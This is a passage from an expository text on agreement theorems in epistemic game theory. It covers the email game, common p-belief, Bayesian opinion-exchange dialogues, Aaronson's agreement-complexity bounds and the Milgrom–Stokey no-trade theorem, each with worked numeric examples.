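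Only Lizzi sees whether it is a good day. If it is, her computer automatically sends Joanna a message, Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent. On a typical good day the computers exchange dozens of messages, which gives the players dozens of levels of "I know that you know".

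Yet if Lizzi stays on bad days, neither of them ever goes. If Joanna's computer has sent nothing, either the day is bad (probability 0.51) or it is good and the first message got lost (0.0049). A bad day is about a hundred times as likely, so she stays. If Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply, either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or the reply did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna stays. By going, Lizzi would lose 4 with a probability of just over a half and gain at most 2 otherwise, so she stays too. The same reasoning applies to Joanna when she is waiting for an answer to her first confirmation, and so on for any number of messages. They therefore average 1.02 each, when they could average 2 if the day were common knowledge.

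Common p-belief makes the result less strange. On a good day, going is worthwhile only if the other player goes with probability at least 2/3, since at 2/3 the expected gain, 2 × 2/3, equals the expected loss, 4 × 1/3. But a player waiting for a reply always puts the probability that her last message arrived at slightly less than 1/2. So however many messages have gone through, it is never common 1/2-belief, let alone common 2/3-belief, that the day is good.

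*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a reply to Rubinstein, introduces a mediator who informs both players symmetrically. The players can then coordinate on the risky action even if the state is at most mutual knowledge, provided that messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above, suppose the mediator writes to both players on a good day and each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. A player who gets the message believes with probability p = 0.99 that the other got it too. This is far above the 2/3 needed for going, so both can go, although neither knows that the other knows.

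### Does agreement break down in the same way?

Suppose Lizzi's computer showed only whether it had sent anything, and Joanna's only whether it had received anything. On a good day, Lizzi would assign probability 0.99 to Joanna having received her message, and Joanna, if she had received it, would be certain that Lizzi had sent it. The good day would then be common 0.99-belief, and both could go. The message counter prevents this by giving them more information. Morris pointed out that better information can, oddly, lower the degree of common p-belief.

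This effect does not undermine agreement. An event is *weak common p-belief* if it would be common p-belief with the agents' actual information or with some of that information ignored. Geanakoplos introduced the notion, and Morris proved that if two opinions are weak common p-belief, they differ by at most 2(1 − p). The bound still holds when information is ignored because merging cells in which Ann's opinion is x leaves her opinion at x. This argument does not apply to a player deciding whether to go, since her best choice depends on what she actually knows.

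Suppose, for example, that Lizzi's probability for rain at noon doesn't depend on how many messages her computer has sent, as long as it has sent at least one, and that the same is true of Joanna and her computer. Neeman's argument, with F as "Lizzi's computer has sent something" and G as "Joanna's has", limits the gap between their probabilities to 0.01, even though they cannot coordinate on going out.

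The five groups of tickets resemble the mail game, but the gap is large for the tickets. In the mail game, the chain starts from a lost first message, which is rare on a good day, and ignoring the later message counts deals with the rest of the chain. In the box, the exceptional group 4 holds about 89 per cent of the tickets, so ignoring information cannot make it negligible.

Morris also proved a partial converse. If an event combines something Ann can observe with something Ben can observe, and it is nowhere weak common p-belief, then for some quantity between 0 and 1 their expectations differ by (1 − p)/2 whenever the event happens. With p = 0.8, their expectations would be 0.55 and 0.45. So weak common p-belief is close to the exact condition for approximate agreement, while coordination needs the stronger common p-belief.

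### (δ, ε)-common knowledge

Neeman's setting requires each of an agent's cells to have positive probability. This excludes the ordinary case in which Ann's information is a reading on a continuous scale, where every single reading has probability zero. Pawlowitsch and colleagues avoid the difficulty by starting from the events an agent can recognise, meaning those she can always tell have happened or not. Exact common knowledge of O requires an event B inside O that both people can recognise. They relax this in two places:

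- Each person need only be able to recognise some event that nearly coincides with B. The states that belong to one of the two events but not the other may have total probability up to δ × P(B).
- B need only lie nearly inside O. The part outside may have probability up to ε × P(B).

O is then *(δ, ε)-common knowledge* on B. If both numbers are 0, this is ordinary common knowledge.

Let O be the event that Ann's posterior lies in one range and Ben's in another. If O is (δ, ε)-common knowledge on B, and 3δ + 2ε is at most 1, the two ranges contain points that are at most (2δ + ε)/(1 + δ) apart. When each range is a single value, this bounds the gap between the two opinions. The formula comes from Neeman's argument. Let F and G be the events near B that Ann and Ben can recognise, leaving out any part that rules out O. In the worst case, with sizes measured in units of P(B), F misses a part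 of B of size δ, G contains an extra part of size δ, and another part of B of size ε lies outside O. F and G then overlap in at least 1 − δ − ε, and G has size 1 + δ. So P(F given G) is at least (1 − δ − ε)/(1 + δ), and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound.

For example, suppose that B is a certain kind of phone call, that each person can recognise such calls with a mismatch of at most 5 per cent, and that in 2 per cent of them the opinions fall outside the stated ranges. The bound is 0.12/1.05, or about 0.114. So Ann cannot be at 60 to 65 per cent while Ben is at 80 to 85, because those ranges are 15 points apart. Ben can be at 75 to 80, which is only 10 points from Ann's range.

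The easiest choice of B is the whole state space. Everyone recognises it, so δ is 0 and the bound is ε. If the prior probability that Ann would end up at exactly x and Ben at exactly y was 95 per cent, then x and y differ by at most 0.05. We can conclude this without considering what Ann and Ben know about each other.

If O is weak common p-belief on the overlap of F and G, it is (δ, ε)-common knowledge there with δ = ε = (1 − p)/p. Conversely, if δ ≤ 1/3 and 2ε + δ ≤ 1, (δ, ε)-common knowledge gives weak common p-belief with p = (1 − max(δ, ε))/(1 + δ). Each conversion loses precision. Starting from p = 0.9 gives δ = ε = 1/9, and converting back gives only p = 0.8. The bound also rises from Morris's 0.2 to 0.3. With a finite table of states, it is better to work with p directly and use Neeman's bound. When the die shows 5, the new theorem gives no bound, because no choice of B satisfies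 3δ + 2ε ≤ 1.

Pawlowitsch and colleagues also prove that the new definition matches both kinds of endless list, including the alternating one that differed from common p-belief when the die showed 3.

### Degrees of belief that are not probabilities

Some models of belief use ranks or other ordered degrees in place of probabilities. Pacuit and Yang (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, asked how much of probability theory the bound of 1 − p needs. They found that the bound amounts to the property that if two events are each likely to degree p given the other, then the degrees of any third event, conditional on one and on the other, differ by at most 1 − p. They proved two general versions of the theorem. Both need a way to add degrees of belief. One also needs a way to multiply them, as in Neeman's proof, and the other replaces multiplication with conditions on which degrees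 people can compare. The results cover conditional probability systems and lexicographic beliefs, in which a second probability distribution breaks ties left by the first. For models that violate the conditions, the bound typically fails or becomes trivial.

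## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

So far Ann and Ben have had only the information the helper gave them. They can also talk to each other, even if only to state their probabilities. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that if two people with a common prior and finite partitions keep telling each other their current probabilities of an event, they end up with the same probability, even if neither mentions any evidence.

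### The procedure and its proof

Keep a list R of the states that someone who had heard only the conversation would still think possible.

1. Start with every state on the list.
2. Ann announces her posterior. Strike from R every state in which she would have announced a different number.
3. Ben conditions on the part of his cell that is still in R and announces the result. Strike out every state in which he would have announced a different number.
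4. Take turns in this way until two announcements in a row strike nothing out.

As when joining cells, the list must include states that Ann and Ben both know to be false.

With n states, the exchange ends after at most 2n announcements. R can shrink at most n − 1 times, because it always contains the true state, and the exchange ends once two announcements in a row leave R unchanged.

The exchange also has to end in agreement. If Ann's last announcement ruled out no states, she would have announced the same probability in every state in R, and the same is true of Ben. Both have heard the whole conversation, so both know R whenever it holds, which makes R self-evident. Their posteriors are therefore common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

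If the state space is infinite, the exchange may never end. Nielsen proved in 1984 that the two opinions still converge to the same value with probability 1, provided that each person eventually learns every opinion the other has held.

### Two dialogues

Suppose the die shows 3, and Ann and Ben write down their probabilities for "four or less" and reveal them together. Both wrote 4/5. Ann would have written 0 if the die showed 6, so Ben can rule out 6. Ann can rule out 5 in the same way. Each is left with {1, 2, 3, 4}, so both raise their probability to 1, as they would have if they had pooled what they had heard.

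If the die shows 5, Ann says 4/5 and Ben says 0. Ann knows that Ben would say 0 only if he had heard "5", so she changes her answer to 0.

Economists often use a longer example with nine equally likely states, represented here by tickets numbered 1 to 9. The helper tells Ann which of {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the ticket, and tells Ben which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} does. The event is "the ticket is 3 or 4", and the ticket is in fact 1.

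| Announcement | Struck out | Reason | Left in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | She would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Ben: 1/2 | 5, 6 | He would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann: 1/3 | 4 | She would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Ben: 1/3 | nothing | | 1 to 3 |

Ann says 1/3 both times, but Ben learns something different each time. When she first says it, her cell could be {4, 5, 6}. Ben's answer of 1/2 then rules out 5 and 6, so if that were her cell, she would now be certain of the event. When she repeats 1/3, Ben learns that the ticket is not 4, and only then changes his mind.

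Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that for any number of steps there is an example in which two people repeat the same conflicting opinions until the last step, and then agree. Ending the procedure as soon as both people have repeated themselves is therefore a mistake, even though in a real argument the repetition would look like stubbornness.

### What the agreed opinion is worth

An agreed opinion may be further from the truth than the prior was. Bonanno and Nehring describe two scientists who both start with a probability of 75 per cent for a false proposition. Each runs a different experiment, which leaves one at 86 per cent and the other at 71. When they exchange these figures, the first moves to 78 and the second to 88, which reverses the order of their confidence. After one more exchange both hold 78 per cent. Neither has made a mistake, because listening to the other person never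 increases the expected squared error of an opinion on average over the prior, but it can mislead in a particular state.

People can also agree without using all their evidence, as when both openly held 2/3 whatever the die showed. For a simpler example, suppose Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin, see only their own, and consider the event that the coins match. Each gives the event probability 1/2 whichever side they see, so announcing their probabilities rules out no outcomes, and both will stay at 1/2 however often they repeat the announcements. If they told each other which side had come up, both would know whether the coins match.

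Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the prior is picked at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange of opinions takes both people to the opinion they would have reached by pooling all their information. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.51. Ann now says 0.51 if she has seen heads and 0.49 if she has seen tails, so Ben can work out her coin from her number. But this works only if she states her probability exactly and Ben knows which number goes with which side of the coin. If she rounds to the nearest five per cent, she says 0.5 either way and Ben learns nothing about her coin, as with fair coins.

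A review of the 1982 paper on the forum LessWrong gives a more realistic example of failure. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90 per cent of the time. Someone tosses it twice. Ann and Ben each see one toss, chosen at random and independently, and neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so each thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the coin favours heads. When Ann says so, Ben infers that she saw heads too. She may have seen the same toss as he did, in which case her opinion adds nothing, so he moves only to about 94 per cent, and Ann then moves to the same figure. If they had told each other which toss they saw, they would have ended at 90 per cent if it was the same toss and at nearly 99 per cent if it was not.

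Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner showed in 2023 that agreement guarantees that nothing is left to pool if the two people's pieces of information are *substitutes*. The value of a piece of information here is how much it reduces the expected squared error of a forecast. Two pieces are substitutes if each is worth no more to someone who already has the other than to someone who does not. The condition has to hold at every stage, given whatever the conversation has made public.

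The proof for exact agreement is short. Once the opinions are common knowledge, Ann's posterior is the same throughout R, so her private information is worth nothing beyond what is public, and the same is true of Ben's. If the two pieces of information are substitutes, together they are worth at most the sum of their separate worths, which is zero, so pooling them would leave the agreed opinion unchanged. The fair coins violate the substitutes condition as much as possible, since each is worthless alone and the two together determine the answer.

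*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) replaces this with a strictly weaker requirement. Roughly, whenever the pooled information would allow a better prediction than a constant guess, at least one person's information must allow one too. The same argument still works, because at agreement neither person's information improves on the constant guess.

How much people lose by exchanging only their conclusions depends on the kind of evidence they hold. Two analysts who have each read part of a stack of similar reports may lose little. Two detectives, one with a fingerprint and the other with a list of whose prints are whose, should exchange the clues themselves, because neither can identify a suspect from one clue alone.

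### How many messages it takes

The limit of 2n announcements is too large to be useful when n is the number of ways the world could be. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proved a limit that depends on neither the number of states nor how much each person knows. Let ε be the gap between opinions that people will tolerate and δ the probability of failure they will tolerate (these are not the δ and ε of (δ, ε)-common knowledge). At some point within the first 1/(δε²) announcements, their opinions are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. This is nearly the opposite of Aaronson's initial conjecture, which was that honest, rational people might keep disagreeing because agreeing takes too much talk.

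The argument uses the average square of the opinions under the prior. Suppose Ann has just announced her opinion X, and Ben has updated his to Y.

1. Take all the states in which Ann would have announced a particular number x. The probability of A across them is x, and Ben now knows that he is in one of them. So his new opinions average x over these states.
2. When numbers average x, their average square is x² plus their average squared distance from x. Over the whole prior, therefore, the average of Y² equals the average of X² plus the average of (Y − X)².
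3. If the gap exceeds ε with probability more than δ, the last term is more than δε². Ben's average square is then higher than Ann's by more than that amount. When he replies, hers overtakes his in the same way.
4. This cannot go on, because a probability's square never exceeds the probability itself, so the average square never exceeds P(A).

In the die example, the average square of Ann's opinion before she speaks is (5/6)(16/25) = 8/15. After Ben hears her, his opinion is 1 or 0 in every state, and its average square is 2/3. The difference, 2/15, equals the average squared gap between her announcement and his new opinion.

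The average square also starts at P(A)² or higher, so it can rise by at most P(A)(1 − P(A)), which is never more than 1/4. This lowers the limit to 1/(4δε²). Two people therefore need at most 16 messages to come within 25 percentage points of each other with probability 3/4. Aaronson remarked that if any two people could do that for a question about global warming in an hour, the world would be a remarkably different place. The limit for coming within 5 points with probability 95 per cent is 2,000 messages, more than people exchange in any conversation.

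Ann and Ben can reach agreement with crude messages, though such messages are not enough to pool their evidence. Suppose an onlooker, Charlie, shares the prior and hears everything but has no private information, so Ann and Ben can both work out Charlie's opinion. If on each turn the speaker says only whether his or her own opinion is well above Charlie's, well below it or close to it, the number of messages needed is still of the order of 1/(δε²).

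Three qualifications limit what the theorem promises:

- The probability 1 − δ comes from the shared prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the pair may be in one of the states where they go on disagreeing. Aaronson conjectured that agreeing within ε in every single state can require an amount of talk that grows with what people know.
- The near-agreement may be temporary. They can come close, and then one more message can drive them apart again.
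- Nothing in the proof concerns accuracy. The people with the fair coins satisfy it before they have said a word.

Some conversations are slow to reach agreement. In one of Aaronson's examples, Ann and Ben each know a private string of fair coin tosses. The quantity they are estimating starts at 1/2 and moves up or down by 2ε at each of many steps, and the direction of each step depends on one of Ann's tosses and one of Ben's. Ann's first announcement reveals a toss. Ben combines it with one of his own to learn the direction of a step that Ann cannot yet see, so his estimate differs from hers by 2ε. His reply reveals his toss and closes that gap, but it also lets Ann work out the direction of the next step. This continues until the strings run out, after nearly 1/ε² messages.

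Announcing opinions is a poor way to communicate here. Aaronson gave an alternative that needs only two messages, one from each person. Each person reports a short run of tosses, replacing them with random ones more and more often further down the list. If the reports stopped abruptly, one person would know a full step that the other did not. The gradual replacement instead leaves many tiny differences in random directions, which mostly cancel.

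The result extends to groups. If N people pass their opinions along a network in which everyone can reach everyone else, directly or through others, the number of messages they need grows in proportion to N and to the square of the longest distance between two people in the network.

### The calculation behind each message

The number of messages doesn't measure the work of producing and interpreting them. To interpret Ann's number, Ben must know what she would have said in every other state, after every possible earlier exchange. According to the LessWrong review, a person who hears that a friend's probability is now 70 per cent will probably have no idea what that implies.

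Aaronson asked whether people with limited computing power could imitate the dialogue so well that a referee with unlimited computing power, who reads the transcript and knows all the private information, could hardly tell the imitation from the real dialogue. He assumed that they can evaluate the quantity in any given state and draw a random state from those that either person would consider possible, which lets them estimate opinions by sampling.

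Sampling fails if the next message depends on which side of a cut-off an opinion falls, since an opinion can lie arbitrarily close to the cut-off. Aaronson therefore had the speakers add a little random noise to every announcement, which hides small estimation errors. Even with the noise, 2/(δε²) messages are enough.

The number of samples does not grow with the amount people know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already 262,144 for agreement within 25 points with probability 3/4. Aaronson concedes that the method is impractical, yet concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement and that the explanation for real disagreement must lie in the priors. His claim about complexity seems too strong. His theorem shows that agreement does not get harder as people know more, but it may be prohibitively hard for everyone, and it remains open how much a better method could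 reduce the difficulty.

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian reasoning with *calibration*, which demands less of the speakers. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time. The paper proves agreement theorems in Aaronson's style from conditions of this kind, which an efficient algorithm can satisfy.

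Calibration can replace a common prior, and the forecasters need not have priors at all. Take all the occasions, over a long run of forecasts, on which Ann said x and Ben then replied y, and suppose the event happened on a share y of them. Ben's average squared error on those occasions is then lower than Ann's by (x − y)². If Ann's next forecast is calibrated in the same way against Ben's, the error falls again by the average squared gap between the two forecasts. The error cannot fall below zero, so large gaps cannot persist through a long conversation. The argument requires more than ordinary calibration, because Ben's forecasts must be right on average for each value of Ann's.

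### Mishearing

Aaronson's noise was small and deliberate, whereas Pawlowitsch and colleagues consider noise that people cannot avoid. Each announcement reaches the listener with a random error, and the exchange goes on indefinitely. If the variance of the error never exceeds v, the average squared gap between the final opinions is at most 2√(v × V), where V is the prior variance of the quantity being estimated. For an event A, V is P(A)(1 − P(A)).

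Suppose P(A) is 1/2 and each announcement is typically off by one percentage point, so that v is 0.0001. The average squared gap is then at most 2 × √0.000025 = 0.01, so the typical gap is at most 10 points. With a typical error of five points, the limit rises to about 22 points. The bound is loose because it depends on no property of the errors except their variance, but it does imply that the disagreement shrinks to zero as the noise does.

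### What an onlooker can tell from the transcript

Someone who sees only the announced probabilities can conclude little from them. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Rational Dialogues*, proved that any finite sequence of opinions, however erratic, could be the beginning of a Bayesian dialogue. The one exception is that if one person announces 0 or 1, the other must immediately agree, because announcing certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

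The proof builds a suitable set of states backwards from the last announcement. Suppose the transcript reads 1/2 for Ann, 1/4 for Ben, 3/4 for Ann and 3/4 for Ben, and the event is that a ticket wins. We can account for it with a box of 22 tickets in four colours:

| Colour | Winning tickets | Losing tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | 1 |
| Blue | 0 | 8 |
| Green | 0 | 2 |
| White | 8 | 0 |

The helper tells Ann either "red or green" or "blue or white". He tells Ben "green", "white", or "red or blue". The ticket is red.

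Of the 6 tickets Ann considers possible, 3 win, so she says 1/2. She would also have said 1/2 in her other cell, where 8 of 16 tickets win, so Ben learns nothing. Of the 12 tickets he considers possible, 3 win, so he says 1/4. He would have been certain if the ticket had been green or white, so Ann rules out those colors. Only the red tickets remain for her, and she says 3/4. If the ticket had been blue, she would now have said 0, so Ben rules out blue and also says 3/4.

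We can put another announcement at the front of the transcript by adding tickets that only the listener can recognise, in numbers that make the speaker's opinion the same in every cell. The first announcement then reveals nothing, and the listener's reply removes the extra tickets. Repeating this step produces any transcript we like. But the box becomes more contrived each time, so the theorem shows that an exchange is possible for Bayesians but leaves open whether it is likely.

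An endless record of two people's opinions can reveal more than a finite one. Di Tillio, Lehrer and Samet (2022), in *Monologues, dialogues, and common priors*, proved that a dialogue fits a common prior exactly when every sequence made by choosing one of the two people's opinions at each stage could have come from a single learner. Suppose Ann's opinion stayed at 1/3 forever and Ben's at 1/2. Choosing from them alternately gives a sequence that never settles. A single Bayesian's opinion about an event settles with probability 1, so Ann and Ben cannot share a prior.

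Reaching agreement also doesn't show that people have reasoned this way. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, describe Morris DeGroot's model, in which people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of their own and their neighbours'. Their opinions also converge on one number in any finite network that connects them all. But if Ann and Ben gave their two opinions equal weight, they would agree on 2/5 when the die shows 5, even though Ben knows that the answer is 0. If it shows 3, both would stay at 4/5.

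A single exchange can rarely show that two people are not Bayesians with a common prior, but a pattern over many exchanges can. After hearing "not 6", Ann at first expects Ben to be less sure than she is. Once she has announced 4/5, she should expect his reply to average 4/5, since he will say 1 with probability 4/5 and 0 otherwise. In the same way, anyone who announces a probability should expect the reply to average that probability. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5 per cent chance of existing by 2050, and Alice, having heard him, says 90 per cent. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his next figure to average 90 per cent, rather than expecting him to concede a little and move to 10 or 15.

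Real arguments seldom look like this. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, compares the usual exchange of small concessions to haggling, and contrasts it with two mathematicians arguing furiously at a blackboard, who five minutes later are still arguing but have swapped sides. Someone with records of many conversations can check for the difference by looking at the replies when a speaker announced about 80 per cent to somebody who had been lower. If the replies are nearly always below 80, the listeners are giving the speakers' opinions less weight than a common prior requires. They may have good reason to if the speakers are often careless or dishonest, but then the disagreement does not come from differing information alone.

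## Deciding whether to accept a bet or a trade: the no-trade theorem

The die shows 5, so Ann's probability for "four or less" is 4/5 and Ben's is 0. A friend proposes a bet in which the buyer pays the seller 50 cents now, and the seller pays the buyer a dollar if the number is four or less. Ann values the promised dollar at 80 cents, so she expects to gain 30 cents by buying. Ben expects to gain 50 cents by selling. Ann and Ben have both calculated correctly and like the terms.

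Ann should still decline. Unless Ben has heard "5", his probability is 4/5 and he wants to buy too. He is willing to sell only when the number is 5, and then Ann is certain to lose. If the die shows 6, the roles are reversed and Ben should decline. If it shows a number from 1 to 4, both want to buy and nobody will sell. Changing the price does not help, because nobody wants to buy above 80 cents. So Ann and Ben never have a bet that both should accept, although their probabilities are 80 percentage points apart a third of the time.

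### Conditioning on acceptance

Ann's mistake would be to use her probability for A when she needs her probability for A given that Ben accepts. Ben's acceptance depends in turn on what he makes of hers, so one correction may not be enough. The full procedure is:

1. For each person, list the cells in which the bet looks profitable on that person's own information.
2. For each cell on Ann's list, recalculate her expected gain, counting only the states in which Ben's cell is on his list. Strike out the cell if the gain is no longer positive. Do the same for Ben.
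3. Repeat with the shortened lists until nothing more drops out.
4. Accept only if your own cell is still listed.

If Ann and Ben share a prior and one person's gain is the other's loss, both lists end up empty. Suppose instead that some cells survived. Let F be the union of Ann's surviving cells and G the union of Ben's. In each of her cells in F, Ann expects a gain given that the state is also in G, so she expects a gain on average over the states in both F and G. Ben expects a gain over the same states for the same reason. But their gains sum to zero in every state, so they cannot both be positive on average.

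*Don't Bet on It* (Geanakoplos and Sebenius, 1983) reached this conclusion by considering how two people negotiate a bet. Two people with different probabilities can always design a bet that seems to favour both. But if they share a prior and know each other's partitions, discussing whether to accept the bet reveals enough information that at least one of them will reject it.

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives a longer example, restated here with tickets. A box holds 100 tickets, each with a number and a colour. Someone draws one, and the helper gives Ann and Ben partial information about its number. Ben pays Ann a dollar if the ticket is red, and Ann pays Ben a dollar if it is blue.

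| Number | Red tickets | Blue tickets | Ann hears | Ben hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

The number is 3. Ann considers 30 tickets possible, of which 20 are red, so she gives herself a 2/3 chance of winning. Ben also considers 30 possible, of which 20 are blue, so he gives himself the same chance.

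In the first round, Ann likes the bet unless she hears "5", and Ben likes it unless he hears "1". Ann has heard "3 or 4", and Ben would like the bet in either case, so she learns nothing new from his acceptance. He learns nothing new from hers either, so if they stop here, they bet.

In the second round, suppose Ann has heard "1 or 2". Ben refuses if the number is 1, so the bet would take effect only if it is 2. Only 5 of the 20 tickets numbered 2 are red, so she should strike out that cell. By the same argument, Ben should strike out "4 or 5", since only 5 of the 20 tickets numbered 4 are blue.

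In the third round, Ann knows that Ben now accepts only if he has heard "2 or 3". She has heard "3 or 4", so if he accepts, the number is 3, where red and blue are equally common. Her expected gain is then zero, and so is Ben's. They might still bet for fun, but any fee or dislike of risk would stop them.

The second question people usually ask, "would the other side take this anyway?", corresponds to the end of the first round. Asking it did not protect Ann and Ben, because each knew at the start that the other was willing. But Ann did not know that Ben knew she was willing, since if the number had been 4, he would have thought it might be 5.

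In practice nobody has the table, but the first correction is often enough to decide. *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations* (Tirole 1982) gives the example of a speaker who states a doubtful proposition at a seminar and offers to bet on it. Listeners who know nothing about it will not bet against someone who has worked on it. Only a listener with a counterexample in mind would accept, so the speaker should not want to bet with anyone who accepts.

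### Milgrom and Stokey's theorem

The simplest case is a bet between two people who care only about money. Milgrom and Stokey proved the result for any number of traders, for goods as well as money, and for people who dislike risk. Their opening example is a grain trader who receives a private crop report halfway through the growing season and must decide whether to speculate on it.

They divide each state into two parts. One is the *payoff-relevant* part, such as the size of the harvest, which affects what people own or want. The other consists of signals, such as the report, which matter only as evidence. The theorem has four premises:

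- **Efficiency beforehand.** Before private information arrives, the goods are already distributed efficiently. No trade that depends only on payoff-relevant events could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. A round of trading in complete, competitive markets would produce such a distribution.
- **No love of risk.** Everyone is averse to risk or indifferent to it.
- **Concordant beliefs.** Everyone assigns the same probability to each signal given each payoff-relevant event.
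- **Common knowledge of the trade.** When they trade, it is common knowledge that the trade is feasible (nobody promises goods that do not exist) and that everyone likes it at least as well as not trading. Their information at that moment includes whatever they have inferred from prices and from one another's behaviour.

Under these conditions, everyone is indifferent between trading and not trading. If everyone is strictly risk-averse, no one trades. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

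Concordance is a weaker condition than a common prior. Suppose a farmer gives a good harvest a probability of 60 per cent and a miller gives it 40. Both think that an inspector will issue a favourable report in 80 per cent of good years and 30 per cent of bad ones. Their priors differ, but their beliefs are concordant because they agree on how likely a favourable report is in each kind of year. They may well trade before the report, since they expect different harvests. The theorem implies that after that trade, the report gives them no reason to trade again.

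### The proof

Let C be the smallest self-evident event containing the true state, as in the proof of Aumann's theorem, and suppose that someone, say Ann, strictly gains from the proposed trade.

1. Consider a plan, made before anyone has private information, to carry out the trade if the state is in C and to do nothing otherwise.
2. C is made up of whole cells of each trader's partition, and in each of those cells the trader likes the trade at least as well as not trading. Averaging over the cells, every trader likes the plan at least as well as no plan, and Ann strictly prefers it.
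3. The plan still depends on signals, because they affect whether the state is in C. For each payoff-relevant event, replace what each trader would receive with its average over the signals.
4. Everyone uses the same probabilities for this averaging, because beliefs are concordant, so the averaged trades still balance. Nobody dislikes the change, because nobody prefers a gamble to its average.
5. The result is a trade that depends only on payoff-relevant events, harms nobody and benefits Ann. The original distribution was therefore not efficient, which contradicts the first premise.

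If everyone is strictly risk-averse, even a trade that leaves them all indifferent is impossible. Carrying out half of the averaged trade would put each trader midway between two equally good positions, and a strictly risk-averse person prefers the midpoint to either.

The argument uses concordance only at step 4. If the farmer thought the report was more reliable than the miller did, they would calculate different averages, and the amounts they expected to receive could add up to more than the total available.

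### How prices respond to private information

Milgrom and Stokey proved that when markets reopen after private information has arrived, there is always an equilibrium in which prices reveal all of that information even though nobody buys or sells. In that equilibrium, the new price of a dollar payable if a given event happens is proportional to the old price times the probability of the signals given that event.

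Suppose the farmer and the miller each own $100 whatever the harvest. Both have logarithmic utility, a standard form of risk aversion, so each divides their wealth between the contracts in proportion to the probability they assign to each one paying. Before the report, a contract that pays a dollar after a good harvest costs 50 cents, as does one that pays a dollar after a bad harvest. The farmer buys 120 good-harvest contracts and 80 bad-harvest contracts, and the miller buys 80 good-harvest contracts and 120 bad-harvest contracts.

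The report is favourable. The two prices become proportional to 0.5 × 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.3, so the good-harvest contract rises to 8/11 of a dollar, about 73 cents, and the other contract falls to about 27 cents. The farmer's probability of a good harvest rises from 60 to 80 per cent and the miller's from 40 to 64. At the new prices, the farmer's contracts are worth 12/11 of the original $100. Spending 80 per cent of that on good-harvest contracts at 8/11 of a dollar each buys exactly 120, the number the farmer already has. The same calculation for the miller also gives the number already held, so neither trades.

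The farmer and the miller could have inferred the report's contents from the change in price, without reading it. The price odds on a good harvest rose from 1 to 8/3, and each trader's own odds also rose by a factor of 8/3, although the price never equaled either trader's probability. A trader can therefore infer the information from the change in relative prices without knowing anyone's wealth, tastes or prior.

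Other equilibria may reveal less. But if traders are strictly risk-averse, have smooth utility functions and each hold some of every good, then in any equilibrium the price change "swamps" each trader's own signal, meaning that a trader who has seen the price change loses nothing by forgetting the signal.

Some earlier economists had argued that traders with private information could profit from it if they were too small to affect the price. Milgrom and Stokey replied that no trader with new information is that small if the others have rational expectations, because any attempt to use the information would make the price reflect it.

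### Comparison with Aumann's theorem

The proofs of the agreement and no-trade theorems both start by adding up the cells of a person's information partition, a parallel that Morris (2009) sets out in *Trade and Information*. Someone who would be willing to trade in every cell of a commonly known event would also be willing if that event were all they knew. But if everyone had only that shared information, and there were no gains from trade before private information arrived, nobody would have a reason to trade.

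For a simple bet, the no-trade theorem is the version of Aumann's theorem for ranges. If it were common knowledge that Ann would buy at 50 cents and Ben would sell, her posterior would be above 1/2 throughout C and his would be below it. The two ranges would then not overlap, which is impossible by Aumann's theorem.

The premise is therefore easier to meet than Aumann's, because it requires common knowledge only of which side of the price each person's opinion falls on, not of the exact opinions. This means that two people can openly disagree and still have no bet that both would accept. When the helper announced an odd number, for instance, it was common knowledge that Ann's probability of 2/3 differed from Ben's, which was 1 or 0. But if Ann offers to buy at 60 cents, Ben will sell only if he knows that A is false, and if she offers to sell at 70 cents, he will buy only if he knows that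 A is true.

For the same reason, someone who states a probability but refuses to bet on it may still be sincere. Betting odds are an old way to measure beliefs, but in Morris's *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information* they give only a range of probabilities. The paper considers two people with different priors, each with private information. Each will bet on the event or against it if the odds are good enough, but will take neither side at odds in between. The result requires signals that vary continuously and smoothly, and fails when there are only finitely many.

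**People who overlook silence.** Careless reasoning can make the no-trade result fail even when the agreement result still holds. Suppose the helper tells Ann "not 5 or 6" if the die shows 1 or 2, "not 1 or 2" if it shows 5 or 6, and both if it shows 3 or 4. Ann considers only what each message says and never asks why he did not give her the other one. Ben hears nothing. He offers Ann a bet in which he pays her $12 if the number is 3 or 4 and she pays him $10 otherwise.

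When Ann has heard one message, she gives 3 or 4 a probability of 1/2 and expects to gain a dollar. When she has heard both, she is certain to win. She therefore accepts every time, and all of this can be common knowledge. But she wins with probability 1/3, so she loses $2.67 on average.

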